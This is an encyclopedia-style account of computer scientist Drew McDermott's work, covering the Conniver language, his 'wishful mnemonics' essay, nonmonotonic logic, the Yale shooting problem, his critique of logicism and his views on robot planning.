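# Drew McDermott: a career in artificial intelligence from the MIT AI Lab to Yale

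## Student and researcher at the MIT AI Lab, 1967–1976

Drew McDermott (1949–2022) was an American computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence, first as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then, from 1976 to 2018, on the faculty at Yale. McDermott worked mainly on planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out how to achieve a goal. McDermott also co-designed a programming language, co-wrote textbooks, led the group that produced a standard notation for planning problems, and published a theory of consciousness. McDermott did early work on the logic of default reasoning but then turned against the approach behind it. People still read McDermott's six-page 1976 essay on the ways AI researchers fool themselves.

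A planning program starts from a description of the world as it is, a description of the world as it should be, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. Usually several actions are possible at each point and each leads to further choices, so the program has to search. The simplest method is backtracking, in which the program tries an action, continues from there, and if it reaches a dead end, undoes the action and tries the next one. Most American AI researchers of the period wrote their programs in Lisp, a language in which programs and data are both lists in parentheses. `(PLUS 2 3)` adds two numbers, while `(JOHN HATES SPINACH)` can be stored in memory as a fact. The words in the second list have no meaning in Lisp, and a program would run just the same if its author changed HATES to X17 throughout, a point McDermott later emphasized.

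McDermott was born in Madison, Wisconsin, the eldest of five children of an agricultural economist and an editor, and was interested in history, philosophy and science from an early age, according to the funeral-home obituary, Beecher & Bennett's *Drew V. McDermott* (2022). He arrived at MIT in 1967 and earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees there. His doctoral adviser was Gerald Jay Sussman of the AI Lab. Their first well-known work together was an attack on a colleague's programming language.

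### PLANNER and automatic backtracking

Carl Hewitt, a colleague at the lab, designed the PLANNER language specifically for AI problems. In PLANNER, the programmer labels each procedure with a pattern for the kind of goal it can achieve. A program then states a goal, and the system looks for a procedure whose label matches. If several match, it picks one and keeps the others as alternatives. If a later step fails, the system automatically undoes everything since that choice and tries the next alternative. Sussman knew this mechanism well because he and Eugene Charniak had implemented a working version, Micro-Planner.

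Sussman (1972) began the February version of *Why Conniving is Better than Planning* by arguing that whoever designs a language imposes a theory of problem solving on its users, because the language makes some algorithms easy to write and others hard. A good language therefore has to discourage bad algorithms as well as save typing. In April McDermott joined as co-author of a second version with the same title, which sets out three complaints about PLANNER (Sussman and McDermott, 1972).

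They argued that automatic backtracking encourages inefficient algorithms. For example, a robot program might choose a block, then one of five places to put it, then one of four grips, only for every grip to fail because the block is too wide. Plain backtracking returns to the latest choice first, so the program tries all 20 combinations of place and grip before it reconsiders the block. The reason for the failure was available at the first attempt, but the system discarded it when it undid the step.

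Their next complaint was that backtracking hides what is happening from the user. A PLANNER program reads as a list of goals and doesn't show how often or in what order the machine will run through them. Their last complaint was that PLANNER misleads its user with, they wrote, "primitives having powerful names whose power is only superficial". For instance, Hewitt's procedures were called theorems, though they were pieces of program and nobody had proved them.

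### Conniver, by way of tic-tac-toe

Their alternative was Conniver, which was running at the lab by May 1972, when *Conniver Reference Manual* (McDermott and Sussman, 1972) explained how to use it. In the introduction, which he signed, McDermott claimed few original ideas for the language. Most of the thinking about data came from Hewitt's PLANNER, the control structure owed a great deal to Daniel Bobrow, and much of the "Conniver philosophy" belonged to Joel Moses. The quarrel with Hewitt was therefore narrower than the memo's title suggests, since Sussman and McDermott kept much of PLANNER's approach to data and rejected its approach to control.

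Conniver is Lisp with two additions. The first is a database of items, each either present or absent. `(ADD '(JACK LIKES LEAN))` makes an item present, and REMOVE makes it absent. The second is the ability to manipulate control, so a program can leave a procedure half finished and come back to it.

The database is organized in layers called contexts, and a program can use a context as a hypothetical world. A new context starts with the contents of the one below it. Changes in the new context do not affect the one below, so the program can return to the earlier state by dropping the new context.

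The manual's first example is FORCEWIN, a fragment of a program for tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses). Given a player and a square, it works out whether playing there now lets the player force a win on the following move. The item `(HAS X 4)` means that X has marked square 4, and `(FREE 4)` means that nobody has. Take a board numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, with X on 1 and 5, O on 2 and 9, and X to move. A call to FORCEWIN for X and square 4 runs like this:

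1. FORCEWIN creates a new context on top of the current one.
2. In that context it adds `(HAS X 4)` and removes `(FREE 4)`. The real board has not changed.
3. A function named MAKEMOVE finds and makes O's best reply. X now threatens to complete a row at 6 and another at 7, and O can block only one of them, say 7.
4. A function named WINMOVES lists the squares that would complete a row for X, and TRY-NEXT takes the first one off the list. Here it is 6. With an empty list the result would be NIL, Lisp's word for nothing.
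5. FORCEWIN returns 6 and the previous context comes back into force, so the imagined moves drop out of view. The programmer writes no code to retract them.

WINMOVES goes through pairs of squares that X holds. Squares 1 and 4 line up with 7, which O has just taken. Squares 1 and 5 line up with 9, which is also taken. Squares 4 and 5 line up with 6, which is free, so WINMOVES records it. McDermott and Sussman call the result a possibilities list. It is ordinary data, so another part of the program can look through it, filter it or add to it.

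In the first version, WINMOVES finds every winning move before it returns anything, although FORCEWIN needs only one. McDermott and Sussman say this can be a bad idea because finding a possibility may take more work than trying it, the next one worth proposing may depend on what happened to the last, and the procedure that makes the list may have no way to determine how many are needed. They fix this by adding one instruction, AU-REVOIR, just after the line that notes a move. WINMOVES then returns a list containing one winning move and a marker for where it stopped. If TRY-NEXT later reaches the marker, WINMOVES resumes there, with its variables and context intact, and continues to the next move. When no moves remain, it ends with ADIEU. McDermott and Sussman call such a procedure a generator, and Python's `yield` statement now provides much the same device.

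When a PLANNER program fails, the system both restores the old state of the world and decides where to resume. Conniver separates these steps. A program drops a context to restore the old state and calls TRY-NEXT to resume, and it can do either without the other. It can keep information from a failed attempt, or skip five candidates that would fail for the same reason. It can also backtrack as PLANNER does, which McDermott and Sussman say is easy to arrange. This means more work for the programmer, since they consider program design "the user's responsibility". Tic-tac-toe is too small a game to show whether people given that freedom write better programs.

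### A program that takes advice

Two years later McDermott had doubts about Conniver too. He expressed them in *Advice on the Fast-Paced World of Electronics* (McDermott, 1974), a doctoral proposal for a program to design electronic circuits. The proposal centered on a conflict between expertise and generality. Programs such as GPS, the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, could attempt any problem that could be expressed to them, but failed on the interesting ones. Expert programs did well in one domain but were useless outside it. Many people at MIT hoped to avoid this conflict by treating all knowledge as procedures and giving programmers increasingly sophisticated languages to write them in. McDermott counted his own work with Sussman among those languages, and thought the approach would fail.

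One reason was that a program can use its knowledge only in ways its author foresaw. A chess program contains knowledge of chess, but its author will have trouble getting it to answer a slightly different question. McDermott wrote that the program is "at best a knower", not the knowledge itself.

The other reason came from TOPLE, a program McDermott had written to find plausible interpretations of sentences. When told that one object was in another, TOPLE inferred that the first was smaller and, if the second was enclosed, also less tall. To compare heights, it looked up facts about the two objects and then about their kinds. McDermott wanted to add a rule of thumb that the bigger of two things is probably the taller, but he found no way to do so without rewriting the comparison routine. He could always imagine a more modular version, but in his experience every interface eventually got used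 up. Conniver didn't solve the problem. Its programs had all the power they needed in principle, but that power was "usually illusory" because two processes can communicate only if each has been built around the other's data and control. Sussman and McDermott had made a similar criticism of PLANNER. In the new design, Conniver remained only as the interpreter underneath all the others.

McDermott's answer was an "advice taker", John McCarthy's idea for a program that need not be brilliant but can use any hint a person gives it. The program would store knowledge as statements and reason from them by deduction, including about what to do next. Each process would also record its own state in the same language, so that a new statement could change how it proceeded. McDermott used "deduction" broadly, to include rules such as one that lets the program assert that there are no blocks in the box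 if it can't prove that there are any.

McDermott offered rules of that kind in reply to Marvin Minsky, who had objected that new information can never block a conclusion in a logical system. McDermott proposed that a program treat "try to deduce so-and-so" as one more action, like looking to see whether somebody is standing in front of you, and take it when it is useful and requires little computation. Another of Sussman's students, Doyle, later based his thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), on the view that reasoning is a kind of action.

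The circuit designer was to be a joint project. McDermott's module would propose circuits, a tester (at first a person) would report how they performed, and a module by Allen Brown would locate the faults. McDermott worked through one case by hand, an amplifier that boosts signals around 455 kHz and rejects all others. The proposer splits the problem into two known circuits, an ordinary amplifier and a tuned circuit, and then has to join them. Coupling them in the usual way, through a capacitor, shifts the tuned circuit's frequency and spoils its sharpness, and the proposer can correct only the shift. Advice attached to the tuned circuit suggests using a transformer instead, which works but needs an expensive extra inductor. A rule that detects expensive parts then triggers a review of the design. The proposer finds that the tuned circuit can serve as the amplifier's output stage, so the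 final design needs only one inductor. McDermott had not yet built the program, and he admitted that without a first version he had little understanding of the harder problems, such as learning from experience.

The thesis, *Flexibility and Efficiency in a Computer Program for Designing Circuits*, came out as a lab report in June 1977, after McDermott had joined the Yale faculty in 1976. In it, McDermott (1977) renamed the two sides of the conflict flexibility, meaning that one can add knowledge piece by piece without disturbing what is there, and efficiency, meaning expert performance. The program was a deduction-driven problem solver with built-in concepts of control. McDermott concluded that flexibility requires a program to reason about its own plans, that shallow reasoning is enough, and that it takes a reasonable amount of resources. The evidence was limited because the program was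 still working on "some modest problems" in circuit design.

### NASL, a planner that doesn't go back

McDermott presented NASL, the interpreter central to this work, in a 1978 paper, "Planning and Acting". In NASL, a task is any describable action, and a problem is a task that the program can't carry out immediately. According to Liu's (1999) summary of the paper, NASL's main loop picks a task that is ready. If the task is primitive, NASL executes it. Otherwise, NASL reduces it to subtasks that together would accomplish it. The loop repeats until no tasks remain.

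The tasks form a network with two kinds of link, one from a task to its subtasks and the other to its successors. McDermott usually gets credit for the term "task network", and the structure certainly appears in the 1978 paper. The network also includes policies, which constrain how the program does other things. Murdock (1997) gives the example of buying all the groceries without spending more than $20.

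NASL acts while it plans, so the earlier argument about backtracking applies here too. A program that has already moved something in the real world can't restore the previous state by dropping a context. McDermott therefore allowed each task only one reduction. When NASL finds several ways to reduce a task, it records the choice as a fact in its database, and "choice rules" supplied by the user rule in, rule out or combine the options. If the chosen way fails, NASL continues from the failure with corrective actions, much as a person would.

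NASL does not look far ahead. If a task requires a condition to stay true for a while and a later step breaks it, NASL waits for that step to finish and then restores the condition. The user has to make sure that this doesn't go on forever. Liu thought the limited lookahead was a big problem, and also doubted the goal of additivity, because a new fact will eventually cancel an old conclusion. McDermott knew about the lookahead problem and proposed a notion of time and events to deal with it. The problem of new facts canceling old conclusions became a research subject at Yale.

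### "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity"

In April 1976, McDermott published a short, funny attack on the field's habits in the newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) opens with the claim that AI has always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of ...". McDermott thought researchers were right to explore weird ideas, since there was no other way to make progress. But the taste for such ideas, together with hacker culture, had ruined the field's self-discipline, according to the paraphrase in Paine (2009), also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. McDermott picked out three faults and confessed to all of them.

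The wishful mnemonic is the one people remember. It is a name that describes what the programmer hopes a piece of program will do. McDermott's example is a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. He argues that this researcher is begging the question until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggests naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

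The same test works on data. AI programs of the time often stored knowledge in semantic networks, in which labelled links join labelled nodes. An IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND, for example, might record that happiness is a state of mind. McDermott recommended replacing such labels with gensyms, the meaningless symbols that Lisp generates on request. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes a version in which STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, so the network now records that happiness is a G1073, "which looks much more dubious". The program runs exactly as before, because the labels' English meanings came from the reader and played no part in the computation.

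The essay thus extends the 1972 complaint about PLANNER's powerful names to everyone. Paine lists "theorem", PLANNER's word for a procedure, among its examples. Conniver's vocabulary is mostly plainer, with names like ADD, FETCH and TRY-NEXT. But McDermott's own 1974 proposal is open to the same complaint, since it describes TOPLE as trying to "believe" that one object is smaller than another and as not liking to hear that a table is in a ball.

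The second fault was to suppose that a program's problems would be solved if its modules could communicate in natural language. One of McDermott's examples is a barn that burned down and was rebuilt. English speakers can say "the barn" without difficulty, but whoever designs the data structure has to decide whether there is one barn or two, and which facts about the old one hold for the new. The phrase makes it seem clear which barn is meant, but the program has no way to determine that.

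McDermott describes the third fault with a sentence familiar from AI papers, that only a preliminary version of the program was actually implemented. A researcher writes version I, finds out what is wrong with it, and then acts as though this diagnosis were the same as writing version II. Paine liked this part best and thought the practice was still common 33 years later. It does damage because version II never gets written, and its supposed existence discourages other people from working on the problem. At the end, McDermott grants that most AI workers are responsible people who produce good work, but adds that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper".

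In 2021 the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell took up McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" in "Why AI is Harder Than We Think", a paper on fallacies in how people think about AI. Mitchell lists the lure of wishful mnemonics as the third fallacy and quotes the passage about UNDERSTAND and G0034, which *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces. More recently Mitchell has written about large reasoning models, the language models that produce a long stretch of text before they answer. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), this writing brought McDermott's phrase back into discussion in 2025 and 2026, now to criticize the way people describe that text.

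The term doesn't obviously fit. McDermott was talking about labels that programmers choose, often before the program does much. Nobody writes a part named REASON into a language model. Its abilities come from training, and people call what it does reasoning after they have watched it solve problems. McDermott's presumption of guilt also lasts only until somebody proves the program innocent, so performance counts, and solving hard new problems is a fair amount of evidence. Paine went further in 2009 and predicted that programs would never understand language, at least not as humans do, but McDermott's rule doesn't depend on that prediction. The renaming test is still useful. Calling the text before the answer "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning" doesn't change the model's scores, but the name no longer implies that this text shows how the model got to its answer, so somebody has to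 test whether it does.

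## Logic, textbooks and a change of mind at Yale, 1976–1987

McDermott joined the Yale faculty in 1976 and became a full professor in 1983. For most of this period he was a logicist. Logicists hoped to write down the knowledge a program needs as logical formulas, and to treat reasoning as deduction or something close to it. McDermott helped start one branch of this work. He and a student discovered a serious flaw in it in 1985, and by 1987 he had publicly given up on the whole logicist programme.

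He also wrote textbooks with Eugene Charniak, who had built Micro-Planner with Sussman at MIT. *Artificial Intelligence Programming* (1980), which they wrote with Christopher Riesbeck of Yale, covers technique, starting with Lisp and moving on to tools that AI programs often needed, such as pattern matchers, indexes for finding stored facts quickly, and deductive retrieval. PLANNER and Conniver had such tools built in, whereas readers of the textbook wrote their own in ordinary Lisp. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (1985) surveys the field, including vision, language, search, logic, planning and learning. It also covers abduction, reasoning from an observation to its probable cause, as in medical diagnosis. Two years later McDermott used such inferences as evidence against the logicists.

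Between the two books AI became big business, and McDermott worried about it. In 1984 he opened a conference panel in Austin, Texas, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. He described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. In his worst case, the big government projects and the start-up companies would all fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this "AI winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but a good part of it had happened by the early 1990s.

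### A logic that can take a conclusion back

In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a proof, so the set of theorems can only grow. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Minsky based his objection to logic in AI on it, since people often drop a conclusion when they learn something new. McDermott had offered rules in reply in 1974, but without a mathematical account of what follows from them.

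McDermott and Doyle (1978), in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, supplied one. The paper came out as an MIT memo and then, in 1980, as a journal article. Its logic adds one symbol, M, to the usual ones. M*p* means roughly that *p* is consistent with everything the program believes. An example from Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, shows what it is for. A student normally meets an adviser on Thursdays, but can't prove that next Thursday will be a normal one. In the notation of McDermott and Doyle, the student's premises are:

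- THURSDAY
- (THURSDAY ∧ M MEETING) → MEETING

The second premise is a default. It allows the student to conclude that there will be a meeting as long as nothing rules one out. The difficulty is circular. Whether the default applies depends on what the student can't prove, and what the student can prove depends on which defaults apply. McDermott and Doyle dealt with this by guessing the answer and then checking it. Take a set of formulas S as a guess at everything the student will end up believing. For every formula *q* whose negation is not in S, assume M*q*. Then add these assumptions to the premises A and deduce everything that ordinary logic allows. If the result is exactly S, the guess was right, and S is a fixed point:

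S = Th(A ∪ {M*q* : ¬*q* ∉ S})

Here Th stands for all the ordinary logical consequences of a set. A formula follows from the premises if it belongs to every fixed point.

In the example, one guess is that S does not contain ¬MEETING. Then M MEETING is among the assumptions, so the default applies and MEETING follows, which agrees with the guess. The opposite guess, that S contains ¬MEETING, fails because the default would not apply and nothing in the premises would produce ¬MEETING. There is therefore one fixed point, and it contains MEETING. If the premises AWAY and AWAY → ¬MEETING are added, every fixed point has to contain ¬MEETING, so M MEETING is no longer available and MEETING no longer follows.

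Premises can have several fixed points or none. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans normally aren't, and that Nixon is both. Nixon is a pacifist in one fixed point and not in another, so nothing follows about his pacifism, which seems right. The single premise M*p* → ¬*p* has no fixed point, because assuming M*p* yields ¬*p*, which forbids the assumption, but without M*p* there is no way to derive ¬*p*, so nothing forbids assuming M*p*.

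McDermott and Doyle proved a completeness theorem for the logic. They also proved that a program can always decide what follows in the simple version, which leaves out "all" and "some". Applying a default requires establishing that a formula has no proof, and no general procedure can do this once those words are included.

M was also weaker than its English reading. The premises M*p* and ¬*p* don't contradict each other in this logic, although *p* is not consistent with a belief in ¬*p*. In a 1982 sequel, "Nonmonotonic Logic II", McDermott tried to strengthen M with axioms from modal logic, the study of necessity and possibility. He built versions on three standard systems of increasing strength, called T, S4 and S5. The S5 version lost the default conclusions, leaving only the theorems of ordinary S5.

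Moore (1985), in *Semantical considerations on nonmonotonic logic*, concluded that all these logics had peculiarities that kept them from capturing the intuitions behind them. He blamed an axiom that McDermott had borrowed, which says that whatever is believed is true. The axiom is harmless when applied to necessity, but when applied to belief it lets an agent believe something only because it believes it. Moore rebuilt nonmonotonic logic as a model of an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs. Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic*, had already objected to the whole enterprise, arguing that it confuses questions about proof with questions about what one should believe.

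McDermott's other logical work of 1982, "A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans", developed the notion of time and events that NASL had lacked. Time in this logic branches toward the future, and each complete path through the branches is a possible history of the world. A program can therefore compare what would happen under different plans. It can also represent continuous processes, such as a tank filling with water. McDermott assumed that a fact, once true, persists until some event "clips" it, an assumption that turned out to be very hard to express in logic.

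### The frame problem and the loaded gun

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had identified the underlying difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem: how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Lifschitz gives an example in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Alice is in a room, and Bob enters. Given an axiom that anyone who enters a room is then in it, one can prove that Bob is there afterwards, but not that Alice still is. One could add an axiom that people stay put when somebody else comes in, but a realistic description of a morning would need an enormous number of such axioms.

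Non-monotonic logic seemed well suited to this. McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal". One general axiom states that a fact remains true after an event unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. A model is a complete description of a world that satisfies the axioms, and a minimal model is one in which no abnormality can be removed without breaking an axiom. A conclusion follows if it is true in all minimal models.

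McDermott and Steve Hanks, a graduate student at Yale, tried this on a very simple story. They described it in a Yale report of October 1985, the 1986 conference paper, and a longer article of 1987. Their axioms amount to this:

- At the start a person (Fred, in most retellings) is alive.
- After any LOAD event, the gun is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when a SHOOT event happens, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive was abnormal with respect to that shot.
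- A fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

Somebody loads the gun, waits and shoots. No axiom mentions waiting, so Hanks and McDermott intended that nothing should change while it goes on. But the axioms have two minimal models:

| | Start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
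| Intended | alive | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | Fred's life, at the shot |
| Unintended | alive | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the gun's being loaded, at the wait |

The intended model comes from working forward in time and assuming that everything is normal for as long as possible. Fred survives the loading, the gun stays loaded through the wait, and the shot then forces an abnormality. Working backward gives the other model. If nothing abnormal happens at the shot, so Fred survives, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded just after the LOAD event, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is the abnormality in this model.

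Every model needs at least one abnormality, because either the gun is still loaded at the time of the shot and Fred dies, or the gun became unloaded earlier. A model with exactly one abnormality is therefore minimal. Circumscription cannot prefer either of these two models, because it compares sets of abnormalities by inclusion and neither set contains the other. It therefore supports only the conclusions that hold in both, namely that Fred is alive until the shot and is either alive or dead after it.

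Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in other logics. When they rewrote the axioms for Raymond Reiter's default logic, the same two outcomes appeared, and McDermott's own logic gave two matching fixed points. The problem also remained when they replaced McCarthy's notation with a simplified version of McDermott's temporal logic. The conflict was surprising because the axioms contain only one default. In the Nixon case, two rules obviously support opposite conclusions, but here the persistence rule conflicts with itself when applied to Fred at one moment and to the gun at another.

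### Repairs

People prefer the intended story because they follow events forward in time. Yoav Shoham, one of McDermott's doctoral students, built that preference into his definition of the right models. In his approach, which Hanks and McDermott describe, these are the "chronologically minimal" models, in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Shoham's logic minimizes what is known about each situation, starting with the earliest, and for a restricted class of theories it yields exactly one such model. Vladimir Lifschitz got a similar result by extending circumscription so that it minimizes abnormality one point at a time, in an order the user specifies.

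Both methods reach the required conclusion that Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied, because the order of time alone produced this result and the logical axiom only restated that order afterwards. They called circumscription axioms "hopefully harmless decorations" on the actual theory. They also doubted that the order was always right. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded.

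In *Logic in AI*, a draft reply to McDermott, McCarthy (1986) raised the related worry that people sometimes reason about the past from the present. Suppose somebody parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. A rule that delays every abnormality puts the theft at the last possible moment, though there is no evidence that it happened then.

Some researchers went back to ordinary logic. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed one such method for worlds whose actions are fully specified. The idea, usually called explanation closure, is to state which actions could explain a given change. If only an UNLOAD event can make a loaded gun unloaded, and the only event was a wait, it follows by deduction that the gun is still loaded. Lifschitz points out that this works easily only when the axioms give the effects of actions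 directly. It is harder when some effects are indirect, as when flipping a switch changes the state of the switch and the other effects follow from how the machine is wired.

Reiter's logic also turned out to handle the shooting example. Hanks and McDermott had tested it with McCarthy's abnormality predicate translated into a default, rather than with the "frame default" that Reiter had proposed in 1980, which says directly that a property persists if it is consistent to assume so. Lifschitz describes how researchers combined this default with a style of programming in which effects are written as one-way rules. From "the gun is loaded and somebody shoots", such a rule yields "Fred is dead". It doesn't allow the reverse step from "Fred is alive" to "the gun wasn't loaded", which the unintended model requires. By 2001 a program of this kind, the RCS Advisor, was checking whether the Space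 Shuttle could still maneuver in orbit after several parts of its control system had failed.

So Hanks and McDermott went too far when they called these logics "inherently incapable" of representing such reasoning. They had shown that a natural set of axioms gives the wrong answer, and that nobody had checked. Their deeper complaint holds up better, since somebody still has to build the direction of cause and effect into the rules. But they had allowed that this complaint might not apply if one could mechanically draw further, unforeseen conclusions from such an axiom. A program that works out maneuvers for a damaged spacecraft does something very similar.

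### "A Critique of Pure Reason"

In 1986 McDermott was circulating a paper against the logicist programme, and *Computational Intelligence* published it in 1987 with replies. Its main target was Hayes's "Naive Physics Manifesto", a call to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in logic before worrying about programs. Reichgelt's (1987) summary of the paper lists Hayes, McCarthy, Moore, James Allen and Jerry Hobbs as holding the logicist position, "and indeed Drew McDermott himself".

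McDermott set out the logicist argument in steps: programs need a lot of knowledge, that knowledge has to be represented in them somehow, researchers can and should write it down before they write the programs, and logic is the notation to use. He accepted the first steps but objected to an unstated premise, that a large part of reasoning is deduction or nearly so. If it isn't, listing axioms and checking what follows from them doesn't test whether the knowledge is any good.

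One of his examples is an empty soda cup. A person who sees it infers how it got there, which is called abduction, but the cup doesn't logically imply any particular history, and the actual cause may turn out to be different. Planning is another example, because people make plans even though too much could interfere for anyone to prove that a real plan will work.

McDermott then examined six defences of logicism. One was that deduction is an idealization of thought. Another was the success of logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements. He knew the defence from non-monotonic logic best, and answered it with the shooting problem. Another defence appealed to "metatheories", further sets of axioms about how to use the first set. McDermott replied that if these could do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

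He did concede that giving up logic would mean losing something. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, describe his example of working out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. This takes facts about wire, holes and the shapes of keys, and nobody would have stored them with that question in mind. If the facts are all written in logic, a program should at least be able to combine them. If a program can use each fact in only one way, somebody has to enter it again for every new use, which McDermott called an unpleasant requirement. He had met this difficulty in TOPLE more than ten years earlier, and he was now giving up his preferred solution without having another.

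McCarthy called the paper a recantation by a prominent advocate and said that he was not discouraged. His *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) answers it point by point. On planning, McCarthy argued that people do something very like proving that a plan will work, but within a simplified model of the situation. Choosing the model and deciding that it fits the world takes other kinds of reasoning as well. This is a good reply, though it concedes part of McDermott's argument. McCarthy also admitted that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it. He replied that his group had already produced two formalisms that handled the Fred example, and that formal non-monotonic reasoning was less than ten years old. He wrote that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise".

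Nobody had such a method in 1986. Language models are now a strong candidate. They learn everyday knowledge from text, and they can give a sensible answer about the paper clip and the keys without hand-written axioms about wire.

Several others who replied thought McDermott was mostly right. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with him about deduction. He argued that most conclusions that follow from a person's beliefs are not worth drawing, so a reasoner has to choose among them based on what it wants as well as what it believes. He proposed treating a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, which a program can compute. But he thought McDermott was too pessimistic in supposing that the only alternative was to start programming at once, because researchers can also specify preferences and plans in advance if they have good concepts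 for them. Doyle admitted that most of the known concepts were inadequate.

Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of the Xerox research center PARC compared McDermott to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe it. They thought logic was useful for checking a line of reasoning after somebody had found it, but that finding it required search guided by knowledge. They agreed that metatheories would have to be complicated, but didn't see why programming them had to be unprincipled. They also denied that one can write the knowledge down before writing the program. In their experience, much of what an expert knows is in no textbook and comes out only when the expert watches a program do something stupid. This is probably the most damaging point made against the logicist method, because it comes from building systems that worked.

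Carl Hewitt, whose PLANNER McDermott had attacked in 1972, found the new critique "somewhat superficial". Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that the real problem was contradiction. In his example, one small theory implies that a nuclear power plant will be safe on a certain day, another implies that it won't, and deduction can't decide between them. Hewitt wanted to settle such cases by debate and negotiation, but gave no procedure that a program could follow.

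Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, joked about disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, but judged McDermott "too reasonable a fellow" to have turned against logic altogether. The argument continued after the journal issue, and in 1989 McDermott's *Review of Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* discussed a textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, both of whom had replied to the critique. Nilsson continued to defend logic, but by 1991 he granted that successful AI systems would probably combine several techniques. McDermott had meanwhile returned to planning, this time for robots.

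## Robots, planning programs and a shared language, 1987–2009

In October 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored a workshop on planning in Santa Cruz, California. McDermott chaired the session on carrying out plans. In his position paper, he wrote that robot sensors were still so poor that researchers who studied how a planner should respond to them might be inventing scenarios that good sensors would make irrelevant. He listed three possible attitudes and gave them religious names. A theist thinks the issues are clear enough to work on now. An agnostic wants to wait for better sensors. An atheist thinks it is a mistake for a robot to have something called a "plan" at all, and that its designer should just write a program to connect sensors and motors.

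### Does a robot need a plan?

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the MIT AI Lab, was among those who rejected planning. *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do* (Brooks, 1987) takes the example of a robot that has to cross a room. A traditional planner issues the step MOVE from A to B and leaves the rest to another program. People who built real robots found that this program also needed a planner, to find a path around the furniture. Some added another planner to decide how to accelerate the motors. A designer could also plan the current in each motor, but every designer eventually stops adding planners and writes a program that does the right thing without planning.

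Brooks wanted to stop much higher up. He had already built a controller that could get from A to B without planning a path. It ran several processes in parallel, one driving the robot toward B and the others steering it away from obstacles. He expected researchers to eliminate the higher planners in the same way. Factory robots offered a precedent. Engineers had once specified exactly where a robot arm should go, which required very precise models and very heavy arms. Some now specified how hard it should push. An arm that presses a tilted peg across a surface will get the peg into a tight hole, even though no program has the peg's exact position.

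Brooks thought theists and atheists could settle the matter by building both kinds of robot and seeing which worked better. He insisted on real robots because people who write simulators are tempted to give the robot better perception than any machine has.

McDermott conceded much of this in his summary of the session, published in Swartout's *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning* (1988). A command such as `(PUTON A B)` was no use by itself, since the robot has to find both blocks, keep hold of one and check that it arrived, with its sensors running throughout. No planning algorithm would make up for poor navigation. But he thought a competent robot still gains by looking ahead. A robot that heads for anything shiny may go up a dead end that a map would have shown, and one with jobs in several places may drift between them instead of doing them in a sensible order.

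The summary also describes how a robot might repair a plan while following it. If a robot finds that a bridge on its route has been destroyed, it first looks for another way over the river and keeps the rest of the route. Each piece of the plan carries an estimate of the time it will take. If the best detour takes far longer than the original crossing, the robot drops that repair and reconsiders a larger part of the plan. McDermott pointed out that if the robot's mission was to cut the road, the missing bridge may mean that somebody has already cut it, but the robot would still look for a detour. He added that the summary combined several people's positions, so "no one will agree with all of it, not even me".

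McDermott gave his own answer in a short 1991 conference paper, "Robot Planning". It began, "We used to know what planning was." Planning had meant finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and he claimed that nobody worked on that any more. The problem was too hard, because the search could take impossibly long, and too easy, because a list of actions is a poor description of what a real robot does. He proposed starting from the program that every robot has. He defined the plan as the part of that program whose future execution the robot "reasons about explicitly", and robot planning as generating, debugging or improving that part.

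By this definition, Brooks's robots have programs but no plans, and the dispute is about how much of its program a robot should reason about. McDermott thought reasoning about a little of it was enough to be useful. A person who sends a robot to fetch something has to name a place, so the robot needs a map that uses the same name. Once it has a map, some route planning takes little extra work. For example, the robot might combine two errands whose routes pass close to each other. But it can do this only if its low-level controllers are also described in terms of places. If one of them consists of "move aimlessly until the ambient light is bright", the planner can't determine where that errand goes. McDermott admitted that the field had no good way even to state that a combined plan must achieve everything the separate plans did.

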